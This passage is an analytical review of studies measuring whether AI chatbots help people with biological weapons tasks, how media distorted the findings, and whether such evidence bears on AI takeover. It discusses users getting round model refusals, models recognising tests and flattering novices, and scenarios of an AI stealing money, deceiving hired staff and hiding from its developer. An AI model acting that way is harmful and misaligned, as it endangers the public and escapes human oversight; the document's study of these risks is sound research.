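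Because so few people finished the later tasks, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis. They combined all five tasks in one statistical model, so that the results on each task informed the estimates for the others. They estimated that a chatbot multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter fewer successes) to 2.62 (about two and a half times as many). They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

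The 1.4 applies to a single task, so it doesn't mean that 1.4 times as many people made the virus. For the three central tasks together, the statistical model's estimate is 1.32, even though slightly fewer people in the chatbot group completed them (a raw ratio of 0.79). The estimate is higher because it also uses results from tasks on which the chatbot group did better. This is a legitimate way to get more from scarce data, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on some to improve the estimates for others.

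Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the chatbot group. A person who fails an early step misses the ones that follow, so this is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The results still suggest that chatbots helped people start the tasks and get further in them, and a longer trial might have let some of those people finish.

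Participants could also have got more out of the chatbots. Forty per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Between the second week and the last, chatbot users became less confident that the models were helping, while people without chatbots became more confident that one would have helped them.

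Some differences between the trial and a real attempt made success more likely, and others made it less likely. The laboratory was free, equipped and stocked, and participants didn't have to hide anything or connect the separate tasks into one project. But they had at most 156 hours, couldn't study at home, and were much less motivated than someone who had decided to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer models and tools had already appeared.

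### The same generation of models on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, found much larger gains than the laboratory trial. Its novices solved biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. All three were also available in the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain the difference in gains.

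Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and a little over 17% for novices with the models, or roughly three and a half times as high. That is a large gain, and much larger than the estimate from the laboratory. According to the abstract, novices with the models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). It compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong.

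| Study | Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8–10 people per group | Written plan | Average score 25% | Average score 63% (Claude Opus 4) |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 57 people | Problems on a computer | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |
| Hong and colleagues, 153 people | Growing cells | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
| Hong and colleagues, 153 people | Three central laboratory tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |

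On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. But the many answers to the written and multiple-choice questions came from only 10 people, who had non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between working with and without the models. The other 47 participants could program, had scientific or technical backgrounds, and typically did one long task each.

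In one of the long tasks, a virology design problem, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that the problem was based on. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, which is no real difference. The researchers' explanation is that participants who had the paper didn't need to search for the information. If that is right, much of the benefit of AI on the other tasks came from finding the relevant knowledge. The evidence is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

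The models also often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of practical molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. People who can't tell good answers from bad ones may discard good ones. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, the models frequently gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices were poorly equipped to notice the errors.

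*LLM Novice Uplift* also reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. This figure is the share of participants who gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, so it would include someone who never asked a question that a model would refuse.

### How much tacit knowledge matters

The difference between answering questions on a screen and doing laboratory work is central to an older dispute about how much a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill gained through hands-on practice, holds novices back. Good written answers are most of what an attacker needs if tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, but if it is a strong one, a novice may be unable to make anything even with a chatbot that answers every question correctly.

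Brent and McKelvey argue that there is only weak support for the claim that building biological weapons requires tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skill that is hard to put into words, and that safety assessments which rely on this claim create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also draw on past efforts to write down how to produce infectious viruses. They use these cases to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that language models can describe those elements in words. They also report questioning three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judge the guidance accurate.

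The example shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills outside an institution, but not how often that happens, because people who try and fail rarely become case studies. It also comes from chemistry, and experiments with living cells and viruses may fail in different ways. The part of the work that concerns AI measured only whether instructions were accurate. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices had eight weeks with newer models, and most of them didn't finish.

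One argument for a strong barrier is that laboratory work depends partly on what Ho and Berg describe as "somatic" tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something repeatedly with their hands, and which neither a multiple-choice question nor a written plan can test. Sceptics add that virology needs well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. YouTube was popular among the trial's participants, which fits the argument about hand skills, since a video can show a movement that text describes badly. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of these skills, because expert virologists don't seem to rank them far above the other obstacles.

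Some of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" to mean both hand skills and the tricks and warnings that specialists share but that never reach a published procedure. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the second kind. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher who worked on the test, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call such knowledge tacit only because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience. A language model can store that many facts, so it may have a great deal of this knowledge without being able to teach anyone the hand skills.

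The laboratory evidence doesn't clearly support either side. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a sign that tacit knowledge may matter less than many people think. Hong and colleagues were similarly surprised when more than half of the people without a chatbot managed to grow cells, a task that depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

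Participants did much worse on the later tasks, but that isn't clear evidence that they lacked tacit knowledge either. In one of these tasks, assembling DNA, they had to choose the right fragments and materials. A correct written answer could have told them which to choose, but the models often got it wrong. A better model could remove this obstacle without teaching anyone a manual skill, so the 2025 result may not last.

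A weak barrier to laboratory work can reduce the uplift from AI. If novices can learn the work from videos and textbooks, the internet group succeeds too and a chatbot has less to add, as happened in Anthropic's pilot. Brent and McKelvey would then be right to worry about how many people could make a weapon, even though a controlled trial would show little difference between people with and without AI.

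### Known weapons and novel ones

All the trials above concern known procedures. The findings have been more reassuring on the companies' higher threshold, which covers helping experts create something new. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that AI was not yet creating entirely new biological threats. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as being more worried about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

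OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent the following month supported that distinction. Specialists from Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences, tried to design new threats with the unrestricted model. They found that it summarised published research well but gave no significant uplift beyond existing resources in designing something new, feasible and dangerous. Anthropic's outside expert reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4 after two days, and saw some uplift in at least one place but little improvement over its predecessor.

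Tests for novel weapons are also harder to interpret, because nobody can safely check whether a new design would work. Anthropic substituted questions about creative but harmless engineering. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45% on them. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score roughly 10%, but no experts had taken the test yet, and Anthropic couldn't say what score would be alarming. In another set of tests, on analysing and modifying pathogens on a computer, models got some of their high scores by finding the answer in published papers. That ability would be useful for copying a known pathogen, but it is little evidence that a model could invent one.

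By early 2026 Anthropic had become more confident that its models had crossed the lower threshold. Transformer reported in February that the company had released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". Nine months earlier, it had said only that it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It didn't believe that Opus 4.6 needed the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, which covers help for more sophisticated groups, including help with designing novel weapons. OpenAI was more tentative about novices. In December 2025 it had described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help them cause severe biological harm.

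Anthropic was also paying more attention to skilled users. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, lists a virology uplift trial among the tests for ASL-4, whereas the trial with Claude Opus 4 had been a test for ASL-3. According to Transformer's summary of expert red-teaming on Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the models generally helped experts work faster, but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about untrained people.

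No published laboratory trial has tested that worry, since Hong and colleagues recruited only novices. Newer models also seem increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, according to Transformer, so a poor score may understate what a model can do. Models have also changed since the trial. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as no more capable overall than the company's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic rated Fable 5's "alignment risk" as very low, but that rating concerns what a model might do in pursuit of its own goals, and a model with a low rating could still be useful to someone who wanted to make a weapon.

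## How findings changed when they were retold

Journalists, campaigners, company executives and other researchers have repeated these studies' findings, often in a single sentence, and tend to make the same few mistakes. They may leave out the baseline, treat having information as being able to build a weapon, or report a precaution as a finding or a forecast as a result. These mistakes make the danger look better established than it is. Writers also wrongly treat null results as proof of safety. Some of these changes first appeared in the researchers' own abstracts or lists of key findings.

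### The MIT exercise in the news

A retelling drops the baseline when it reports what people did with a model but leaves out what they had, or could have had, without it. In the methods section of their paper on the 2023 classroom exercise, Soice and colleagues mention that students could "use personal devices to query search engines". Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) reported that "within one hour the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens", which credits only the chatbots. Axios took this almost word for word from the paper's abstract, which doesn't mention the search engines either. A reporter couldn't have supplied the missing comparison, because nobody had run one.

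Treating information as the ability to make a pathogen is a bigger jump. Business Insider's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023) appeared within a day of the Axios story and relied on it. The headline also described the pathogens as ones the students "could spread". But Soice and colleagues had written about "publicly known potential pandemic pathogens", so the pathogens weren't new. They had also noted that the laboratory work was beyond the students' skills, so the students had nothing to spread. Below the headline, Business Insider more accurately described the chatbots as providing information.

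A forecast reads like a result when a writer removes the future tense and the conditions. Soice and colleagues predict in their abstract that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". The Decoder's headline, *AI chatbots allow amateurs to create pandemic viruses*, uses the present tense and drops the condition. In a sceptical review, Peppin and colleagues quote the same sentence but replace "as soon as they are credibly identified" with an ellipsis, which makes the claim look bolder than it was.

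A short account can prevent most misunderstanding by including a brief qualification. Science|Business' *Scientists grapple risk artificial intelligence created pandemics* reported that chatbots could give instructions for obtaining deadly pathogens, "albeit incomplete ones".

The journal *Science* also ran a news story on the exercise, by Robert F. Service. MIT News quotes the story's warning that a person with "no science background and evil intentions" could use AI to design a pandemic virus and order it. The paper is at least as alarming. Soice and colleagues write in their summary that AI threatens to let people without laboratory training "identify, acquire, and release" such viruses, which adds the step of releasing one.

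In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2024, Lentzos and colleagues wrote that a "slew of reports" followed the *Science* story and helped make leading policymakers aware of the issue. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, warned before his AI safety summit in November 2023 that AI could make it easier to build biological weapons, and the leaders who attended repeated the concern in a declaration. Around the same time, the Biden administration ordered a study of how AI might help people plotting to develop such weapons. Lentzos and colleagues don't quote any official who cites the exercise, and OpenAI and Anthropic had also published warnings in 2023, so the exercise's influence is hard to judge.

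Lentzos and colleagues call the participants in the study by Soice and colleagues "undergraduate students", a term the study itself never uses. Soice and colleagues describe "non-scientist students and instructors" and report that people with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part, which suggests that the class was not made up only of undergraduates. Axios had used the label more than a year earlier, in June 2023, and MIT News had summarised the Axios story as being about "an undergraduate class". Peppin and colleagues also use the label in a table. It may be partly right, because Soice and colleagues don't specify which degrees the students were taking.

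Whether the participants were undergraduates makes little difference to the result, but the label spread through the literature without support from the original paper. Lentzos and colleagues also call the exercise a "thought experiment", although the participants questioned actual chatbots and got relevant answers. According to the same MIT News summary, the chatbots supplied information "not commonly known among experts", but Soice and colleagues thought the chatbots had mostly found what an expert would have picked.

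### How RAND's null result became reassurance

Someone who reads "we found no difference" as "there is no difference" mistakes a null result for proof of safety. RAND's 2024 trial had too few teams to rule out a modest benefit, and Mouton and colleagues warned that it couldn't prove there was no risk. Yet they wrote in their key findings that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond the capability frontier of LLMs [large language models] as assistive tools". This claim about what the models could do is stronger than the trial could support, especially since one of the two chatbots refused many of the questions.

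Soon afterwards, somebody shared the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about AI and pandemics. The poster said they had probably repeated earlier claims about the danger in a monthly newsletter and in private conversations, so they thought it important to publicise a negative result. This is good practice, and few people who repeat an alarming finding tell their readers when a better study disagrees.

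The post's summary still slightly overstated the result by saying the experiment suggested that existing models don't make attacks easier to plan. But the author also quoted RAND's warning that differences between teams probably mattered more than access to a chatbot. Readers then added limits that the summary had left out. One pointed out that RAND had tested chatbots with their safeguards in place, so the result might not apply to a model that anyone could retrain. Another brought up the late-joining team that was skilled at getting round refusals and had the highest score, and the author agreed that the summary should have mentioned it. Only people who read the whole discussion got a fairly accurate picture of the trial.

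Later in 2024, Peppin and colleagues used the RAND trial in a broader argument. They concluded that access to information through current language models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" that someone could plan and carry out an attack, compared with access to the internet. In the abstract, they write that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". They hedge both statements with "suggests that", but the evidence is too thin to support even the hedged claims.

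Peppin and colleagues relied on three comparisons, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that all of them had found "a non-significant increase in risk". OpenAI's estimate was positive, but RAND's average went down. The RAND and OpenAI researchers graded plans and answers rather than measuring risk. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3, and Peppin and colleagues' own table lists the statistical significance of that result as unclear.

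The word "current" is also a problem, because the newest model in their table is Claude 3 and newer ones were available by December 2024. Critics often object when someone uses a test of one model to draw conclusions about a more capable one, and that objection applies equally to reassuring conclusions.

Elsewhere, Peppin and colleagues make the more modest claim that the available scientific evidence does not support the popular concerns, which is different from showing that the concerns are mistaken. Their claim was a fair reading of the trials published at the time.

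They also quote an American government commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". The commission's stated reason was that the models provide no information beyond what is on the internet, so it probably used "significantly" to mean "by much". Readers who know the trials may easily think it meant statistical significance.

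The laboratory trial with 153 novices, published in February 2026, can be misread in the same way. Transformer reported that the models "didn't significantly help", which is correct, but readers could easily take it to mean that the trial had precisely measured a small effect. *Bio hazards*, another article on the trial, reports four completions with a chatbot and five without. It also quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". These details show how few successes the comparison rests on and suggest why the models may have failed to help.

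### What Amodei told the Senate

In July 2023, Amodei told senators that models could already fill in some of the harder steps towards a biological weapon. He extrapolated that they might fill in all of them within two to three years if nobody put suitable safeguards in place. He clearly distinguished this extrapolation from the test results, which he called "the first, nascent signs of risk".

He based the extrapolation on growth in computing, and urged the senators to "skate to where the puck is going". By his estimates, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. He suggested multiplying the three as a rough measure of an AI system's power. That gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

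The forecast is weakest where it infers biological ability from computing power. Amodei gave no measurements of how many of the missing steps a model gains when its training compute grows tenfold. Anthropic had noticed that larger models seemed more capable, which supports the forecast's direction but not its date.

He also discussed biology separately from the idea of AI escaping human control. He listed the misuse of biology as a medium-term risk, and threats to humanity as a whole from very autonomous AI among the long-term risks, which he admitted "might sound like science fiction". The tests he described were about people misusing a model, and he didn't offer them as evidence that an AI would attack anyone.

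News reports blurred these distinctions in different ways:

- The Washington Times (2023) reported Anthropic as warning that AI "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons" among irresponsible people. This leaves out the condition about safeguards and turns "a substantial risk" into a certainty. Further down, the newspaper did mention that the tools were showing early danger signs.
- Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* said that Amodei feared this could happen "in as little as two years". That is a fair statement of the early end of his range, though it also omits the condition.
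- TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported him as saying that AI was "not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon". He had told the senators that models could already help with some steps. The full headline also links the bioweapons risk to human extinction, which he had discussed separately, and the story promotes him to senator.

Reporters may not be entirely to blame for leaving out the condition about safeguards, since someone who listened to the hearing without reading the written testimony could easily have missed it. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* shows that Amodei included the finding about "some of these steps" in his spoken remarks. But as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, his forecast goes straight from AI filling in "all the missing pieces" to many more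 people carrying out large-scale attacks. In the written testimony, the condition comes between the two.

The forecast was conditional on a lack of safeguards, and the leading companies did add them, so the absence of attacks doesn't refute it. Tests of models without those safeguards are a better check. The novices in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, about two years after the testimony, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Most of the novices didn't complete the core tasks.

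Newer models do better in written tests. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology uplift trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview. People who used Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for users of Claude Opus 4.6. Published tests therefore show the models supplying more of the missing information, but don't show them supplying all of it.

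### Amodei's 2026 essay

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again combines company tests with extrapolation, but here the two are harder to separate. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed models might already be giving substantial uplift in several areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".

The closest published result is from Anthropic's planning trial, in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with basic internet resources. This ratio compares average marks for written plans, not chances of success. Every participant made at least one critical error.

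His sentence also leaves out the comparison group. Anthropic had explained that these trials needed to compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which was the internet. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) includes the control group in a summary of only a few lines.

Amodei hedges with "may" and "perhaps", and he may have had unpublished measurements in mind. The laboratory trial came out a month after his essay, but it tested models from the same period. Its best estimate was a slight fall in the rate of completing the core tasks, with a margin of error that included a doubling and just excluded a tripling. The participants were novices working with harmless materials, so the trial doesn't rule out larger gains for other people or other tasks.

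He is less careful about the past, writing that by the end of 2023 models were "clearly providing information beyond what Google could give" for some steps. In 2023 he had called this help incomplete and unreliable, and RAND's researchers had seen no critical information of this kind in their trial. Anthropic hasn't published the answers it saw, so readers can't check whether the advantage over Google was clear.

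The rest of his argument has not been tested. He thinks models without safeguards are probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process, which he compares to weeks or months of technical support. He argues that people who can make such a weapon today rarely want to, because they tend to have stable lives and a lot to lose, and that a capable AI would give the same ability to people who do want to kill.

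Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Amodei would expect this if skill and malice seldom go together, so it doesn't refute him. But it is equally compatible with the view that almost nobody, skilled or not, wants to attack people in this way.

Amodei considers this the best objection to his view. He accepts that an attacker might fear infection, find that disease doesn't suit their violent fantasies, or lack the patience for months of work. He would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible. He still sees a serious risk across millions of people over several years, because one person with the motive is enough. This is a reasonable argument about probabilities, but the company's tests measured what people could write with a model's help, so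 they provide no evidence about how many would want to use it.

### Whether a ratio triggered the safeguards

A retelling can turn a precaution into a finding, as when a company acts because it can't rule out a risk and someone reports that the company has established that the risk exists. When Anthropic announced the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in *Activating ASL3 protections*, it wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections". Eight months later, Amodei wrote in his essay that the measurements had led Anthropic to decide that the model "needed to be released under our AI Safety Level 3 protections".

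In one sense, both statements are true. Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards if a model had reached the threshold or if the company hadn't shown that the model was far enough below it. So the policy required them for Claude Opus 4, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. Most readers of the essay won't know this and are likely to read "needed" as a claim about the model's abilities.

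The distinction also confuses people who follow the subject closely. In a comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader said they were "slightly confused" about how the company distinguished a model that had reached the threshold from one it treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases, so the company's actions don't show outsiders which case applies.

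Some later accounts go further and claim that the 2.53 ratio triggered the safeguards. Anthropic's own documents don't support this. The ratio was below the company's lower threshold of 2.8, though close enough to cause concern. It was also one result among many, as the system card lists ten kinds of biological test. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a longer report on the safeguards, Anthropic explains that it had decided to prepare them before Claude Opus 4 came out because it expected future models to come closer to the threshold.

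Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's stated reason, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". A writer can therefore accurately say that the trial contributed to the decision, and can reasonably say, as in Perrigo's headline, that the new model triggered the safeguards, because Anthropic activated them for its release. But it is wrong to treat a single ratio as the cause, because that makes it sound as if the model failed a test with a fixed pass mark.

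Some news coverage of the same release was careful. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quoted both the testers' concern about "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the process and Anthropic's warning about the models' critical errors.

### Judging the scenarios at two dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* that in late 2025 a model called Agent-1 "could offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". Because that date has passed, the forecast can fairly be judged both by the evidence they had and by the evidence that has appeared since.

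The published controlled trials by RAND and OpenAI, both more than a year old by then, didn't support the word "substantial". RAND had found no measurable benefit, and OpenAI's experts had gained a little under one point on a ten-point scale with an unrestricted model.

Kokotajlo and colleagues have a good defence. Their stated aim was to predict the future accurately, and they were describing a model that didn't exist yet, so a test of an old model couldn't show what it would do. In the story, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 200 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. Mouton and colleagues themselves warned that they hadn't measured how far the chatbots of 2023 were from being useful to an attacker.

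This defence answers the claim that the RAND trial refuted the forecast. It explains less well why the forecasters expected substantial help by late 2025 in particular, because the trends they extended, in computing power, algorithms and test scores, don't measure how much better people do with a model's help. The defence also holds only until that date, after which the forecast has to match the models that exist.

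By that standard, the sentence has held up fairly well, partly because of the word "designing". If "designing" means planning the use of a known weapon, there is now decent evidence for the claim. In Anthropic's trial, plans made with Claude Opus 4 were much better, and on computer-based biology problems the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with mid-2025 models as for novices with only the internet. If "designing" means inventing a new weapon, the evidence is weaker, because the specialists who tried this with ChatGPT agent in 2025 found no significant uplift. If a reader takes the sentence to mean that terrorists could *make* the weapon, the laboratory trial doesn't clearly support it.

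The AI Futures Project based its "on track" grade for the sentence on the companies' precautionary ratings, and so treated a precaution as a finding. Anthropic's planning trial would have been better support.

Most of the other passages are about dates that haven't arrived, or about events that no uplift trial could test.

| Passage | Evidence when written, early 2025 | Evidence by October 2026 | Fidelity to the evidence |
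|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, July 2027: a retrained model instructs amateurs so well that a leaked copy might destroy civilisation | Gopal and colleagues had shown that retraining removes refusals, but no trial linked good instructions to success in the laboratory | Large gains on written tasks, no clear gain in the laboratory | The instructions are plausible; the claim about civilisation has no support from either date |
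| *AI 2027*, October 2027: leaked evaluations show extreme capabilities | Models had near-perfect scores on some tests of textbook knowledge | OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test | Faithful if "capabilities" means test scores |
| *AI 2027*, December 2027: the feared attacks have not appeared | No known AI-enabled biological attack | In January 2026 Amodei wrote of attackers using language models, but not with biology | Faithful so far |
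| Clymer, late 2025: an unguarded model would train terrorists in chemical weapons | The biology trials do not cover chemistry | The same | The biology trials can't settle it |
| Clymer, 2026: an AI creates mirror life in months | Scientists expected this to take at least a decade | Amodei wrote that it would take a far more capable AI than any in existence in January 2026 | Faithful about the scientists; the faster date is invention |

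Amodei quotes the 2024 report on mirror life, which concluded that mirror bacteria could plausibly be created "in the next one to few decades". Clymer fairly summarizes the early end of that range as "at least a decade away". In his story, an AI creates them in 2026, but he tells readers that his guesses are probably far off. Readers can therefore distinguish the scientists' estimate from the fiction. It is harder to make that kind of distinction in Amodei's sentence about doubling or tripling the likelihood of success.

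## From helping a person to an AI taking over

Uplift studies test people using a model. A takeover scenario also depends on the last two steps of the five-step argument, which are that a model's ability to help a person shows what an AI could do for its own ends, and that the harm would be large enough to end human control. The studies provide a little evidence on whether an AI could act alone and almost none on whether it would end up in charge.

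### What the person contributes

Evidence about a model's knowledge carries over most easily from human trials to an AI acting alone. A model that can give a novice the right answer also has that information without the novice. Human trials may even understate a model's knowledge, since models often scored higher alone than novices did using them.

Troubleshooting carries over less well. A model can suggest why an experiment failed, but someone has to look at the dish, describe it accurately and try the suggested fix. An AI without a human partner would need cameras and instruments, or reports from workers who might be careless. It would also have to catch its own mistakes, and in the 2026 laboratory trial the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks.

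The participants and researchers provide everything else.

| What the work requires | Who provides it in an uplift trial | What an AI acting for itself would need |
|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | The model, the internet and the participant | Its own knowledge |
| Noticing errors | Mostly the participant | Reliable checks on its own work |
| Manual work | The participant | People or robots |
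| A laboratory and materials | The researchers | Money and access |
| A goal | The researchers, who set the task | A harmful goal of its own |
| Secrecy | Nobody, because the trial is legal | A way to hide from its developer and the authorities |

Uplift is also the wrong quantity to measure for an AI acting alone, because it compares people who have a model with similar people who don't. The relevant measure is how often the AI would succeed, and a model's uplift can be a poor guide to that. Suppose a team of experts succeeds half the time, with or without a model. The uplift is zero, but the model may contain all the knowledge the experts have. Another model might triple novices' success rate by explaining each step clearly, and still be unable to do any of the steps without them.

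A human trial therefore provides little evidence about the danger from an autonomous AI, whether the result is null or a large uplift.

Uplift studies don't measure whether a model would try to cause harm. The researchers choose the goal and often use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A model that explains a dangerous procedure on request is following an instruction, whereas the AI in a takeover scenario pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Testing whether a model refuses wouldn't settle this either, because it could refuse a stranger's request and still have harmful goals of its own.

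### Hiring people who do not know the aim

Clymer's fictional AI hires staff to do its laboratory work, and they think they are looking for a cure. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about threats to human survival, similarly suggests that a real AI could steal money online, from a bank for example, and "simply hire people" for whatever work it needed.

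To hire people for the work, the AI would have to get the money and keep it, pass as a legitimate employer, and judge from a distance whether the work was any good. It would have to keep this up for months without raising suspicion at the bank, the laboratory or the company running the AI. Each of these may be possible, but each needs its own evidence, and a trial in which volunteers knowingly use a chatbot in a laboratory provided free of charge doesn't supply it.

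Choosing the staff also involves a trade-off. Experienced biologists would need less guidance than novices and make fewer mistakes, but they would be better at recognising what they were making. Novices would be easier to fool, but most of those in the laboratory trial couldn't finish the work.

People sometimes build things without knowing what they are for. Most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. But a government ran the project, guarded the sites and could punish anyone who talked, and the scientists at the centre of it knew what they were building. The example shows that an employer can hide a project's purpose from most of a large workforce, but not that it can do so without loyal experts or the power of a state.

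An AI that employed expert biologists might need less biological knowledge than a chatbot that guides novices, but more skill at management and deception. Researchers could test the management skill safely by having an AI agent run a harmless project through paid contractors, then recording how much got done and how many contractors worked out the project's purpose. This test would be more relevant to Clymer's story than another trial of whether novices can follow a chatbot's instructions.

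Robots are the other possible source of labour. In a paper for policymakers on robotics and advanced AI, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI-enabled actors. It adds that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if applied properly. RAND's warning concerns robots that may become common, and it doesn't show that today's robots could run a biology laboratory. In *AI 2027*, the AI has a huge robot workforce by the time it attacks, so the attack doesn't depend on deceiving staff, but it can't happen until a robot economy exists.

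### Agents that operate biological software

Tests in which an AI does the work itself are better evidence for the fourth step. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could use specialised software for biological research. This software can predict how a protein will behave or propose a new one, and running it usually takes expertise. The researchers were mainly worried about misuse, since an agent that can run the software could save a malicious person from learning it. But the agents worked without human help, so the results are also evidence about what an AI could do alone.

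Lee and colleagues tested seven models released between February and April 2026, three of which had public weights. In the first part, agents with web access answered 61 questions about which program would suit a given task. They answered each question twice, once by choosing from 53 options and once by naming a program themselves, and the researchers repeated the whole test three times.

Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the multiple-choice version of questions that described only a function, such as designing a protein. Many scores fell to between about 30% and 70% on questions that described a biological project with some potential for harm. Refusals caused part of the drop, but models also did worse on the questions they answered. The two sets contained different questions, so the drop doesn't show how much the added context lowered scores.

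In the second part, agents had to operate two programs. They had to use the first, which makes predictions about viral proteins, to reproduce calculations from a published paper after the researchers had removed the relevant tables. They had to use the second, which designs proteins, to redesign an existing protein. Each agent got ten attempts at each version of a task. Lee and colleagues scored the second task on whether the agent used the right functions and produced output that passed basic checks, such as having an appropriate length. They didn't test whether any of the proteins would work.

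Most of the models that attempted the tasks could complete them, but not every time. Failures often came from a single mistake, such as mishandling part of a data file. One model often stopped early because it wrongly assumed its computer wasn't powerful enough. Giving the agents more biological information didn't reliably help, and on one version of the protein design task it seemed to worsen their results. The models with public weights did about as well as the others, although the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference in design ability.

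This is evidence that current agents can do some of the computer work that used to require a trained person. That work is a small part of any real project. The researchers had already installed the software and downloaded the code, and all the work took place on computers. The study also had no human comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift. Lee and colleagues call for later studies with human baselines, complete design workflows and safe laboratory checks.

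Lee and colleagues' caveats have different implications for misuse and for takeover. They think the tests may underestimate the risk of misuse because a person could step in and correct an agent's mistakes. An AI acting for itself might have no such person, so the relevant measure for takeover is how reliably agents work alone. Two of the models they expected to be among the most capable, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused most of the tasks involving viral proteins or had them blocked by filters. Refusals and filters protect against misuse, but they leave the models' abilities on those tasks largely unmeasured, and an AI with a harmful plan of its own would have no reason to refuse to carry it out.

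Occasional slips matter more as a project gets longer. If an agent gets each stage right 90% of the time and never notices its errors, it will complete ten stages in a row about 35% of the time:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If an agent notices every failure and can retry each stage once, its chance of completing all ten stages rises to about 90%. These invented numbers illustrate why an agent's ability to check its work can matter as much as its ability to do the work. A failed calculation on a computer may produce an error message within seconds, whereas a laboratory experiment can take days to fail and give no clear reason.

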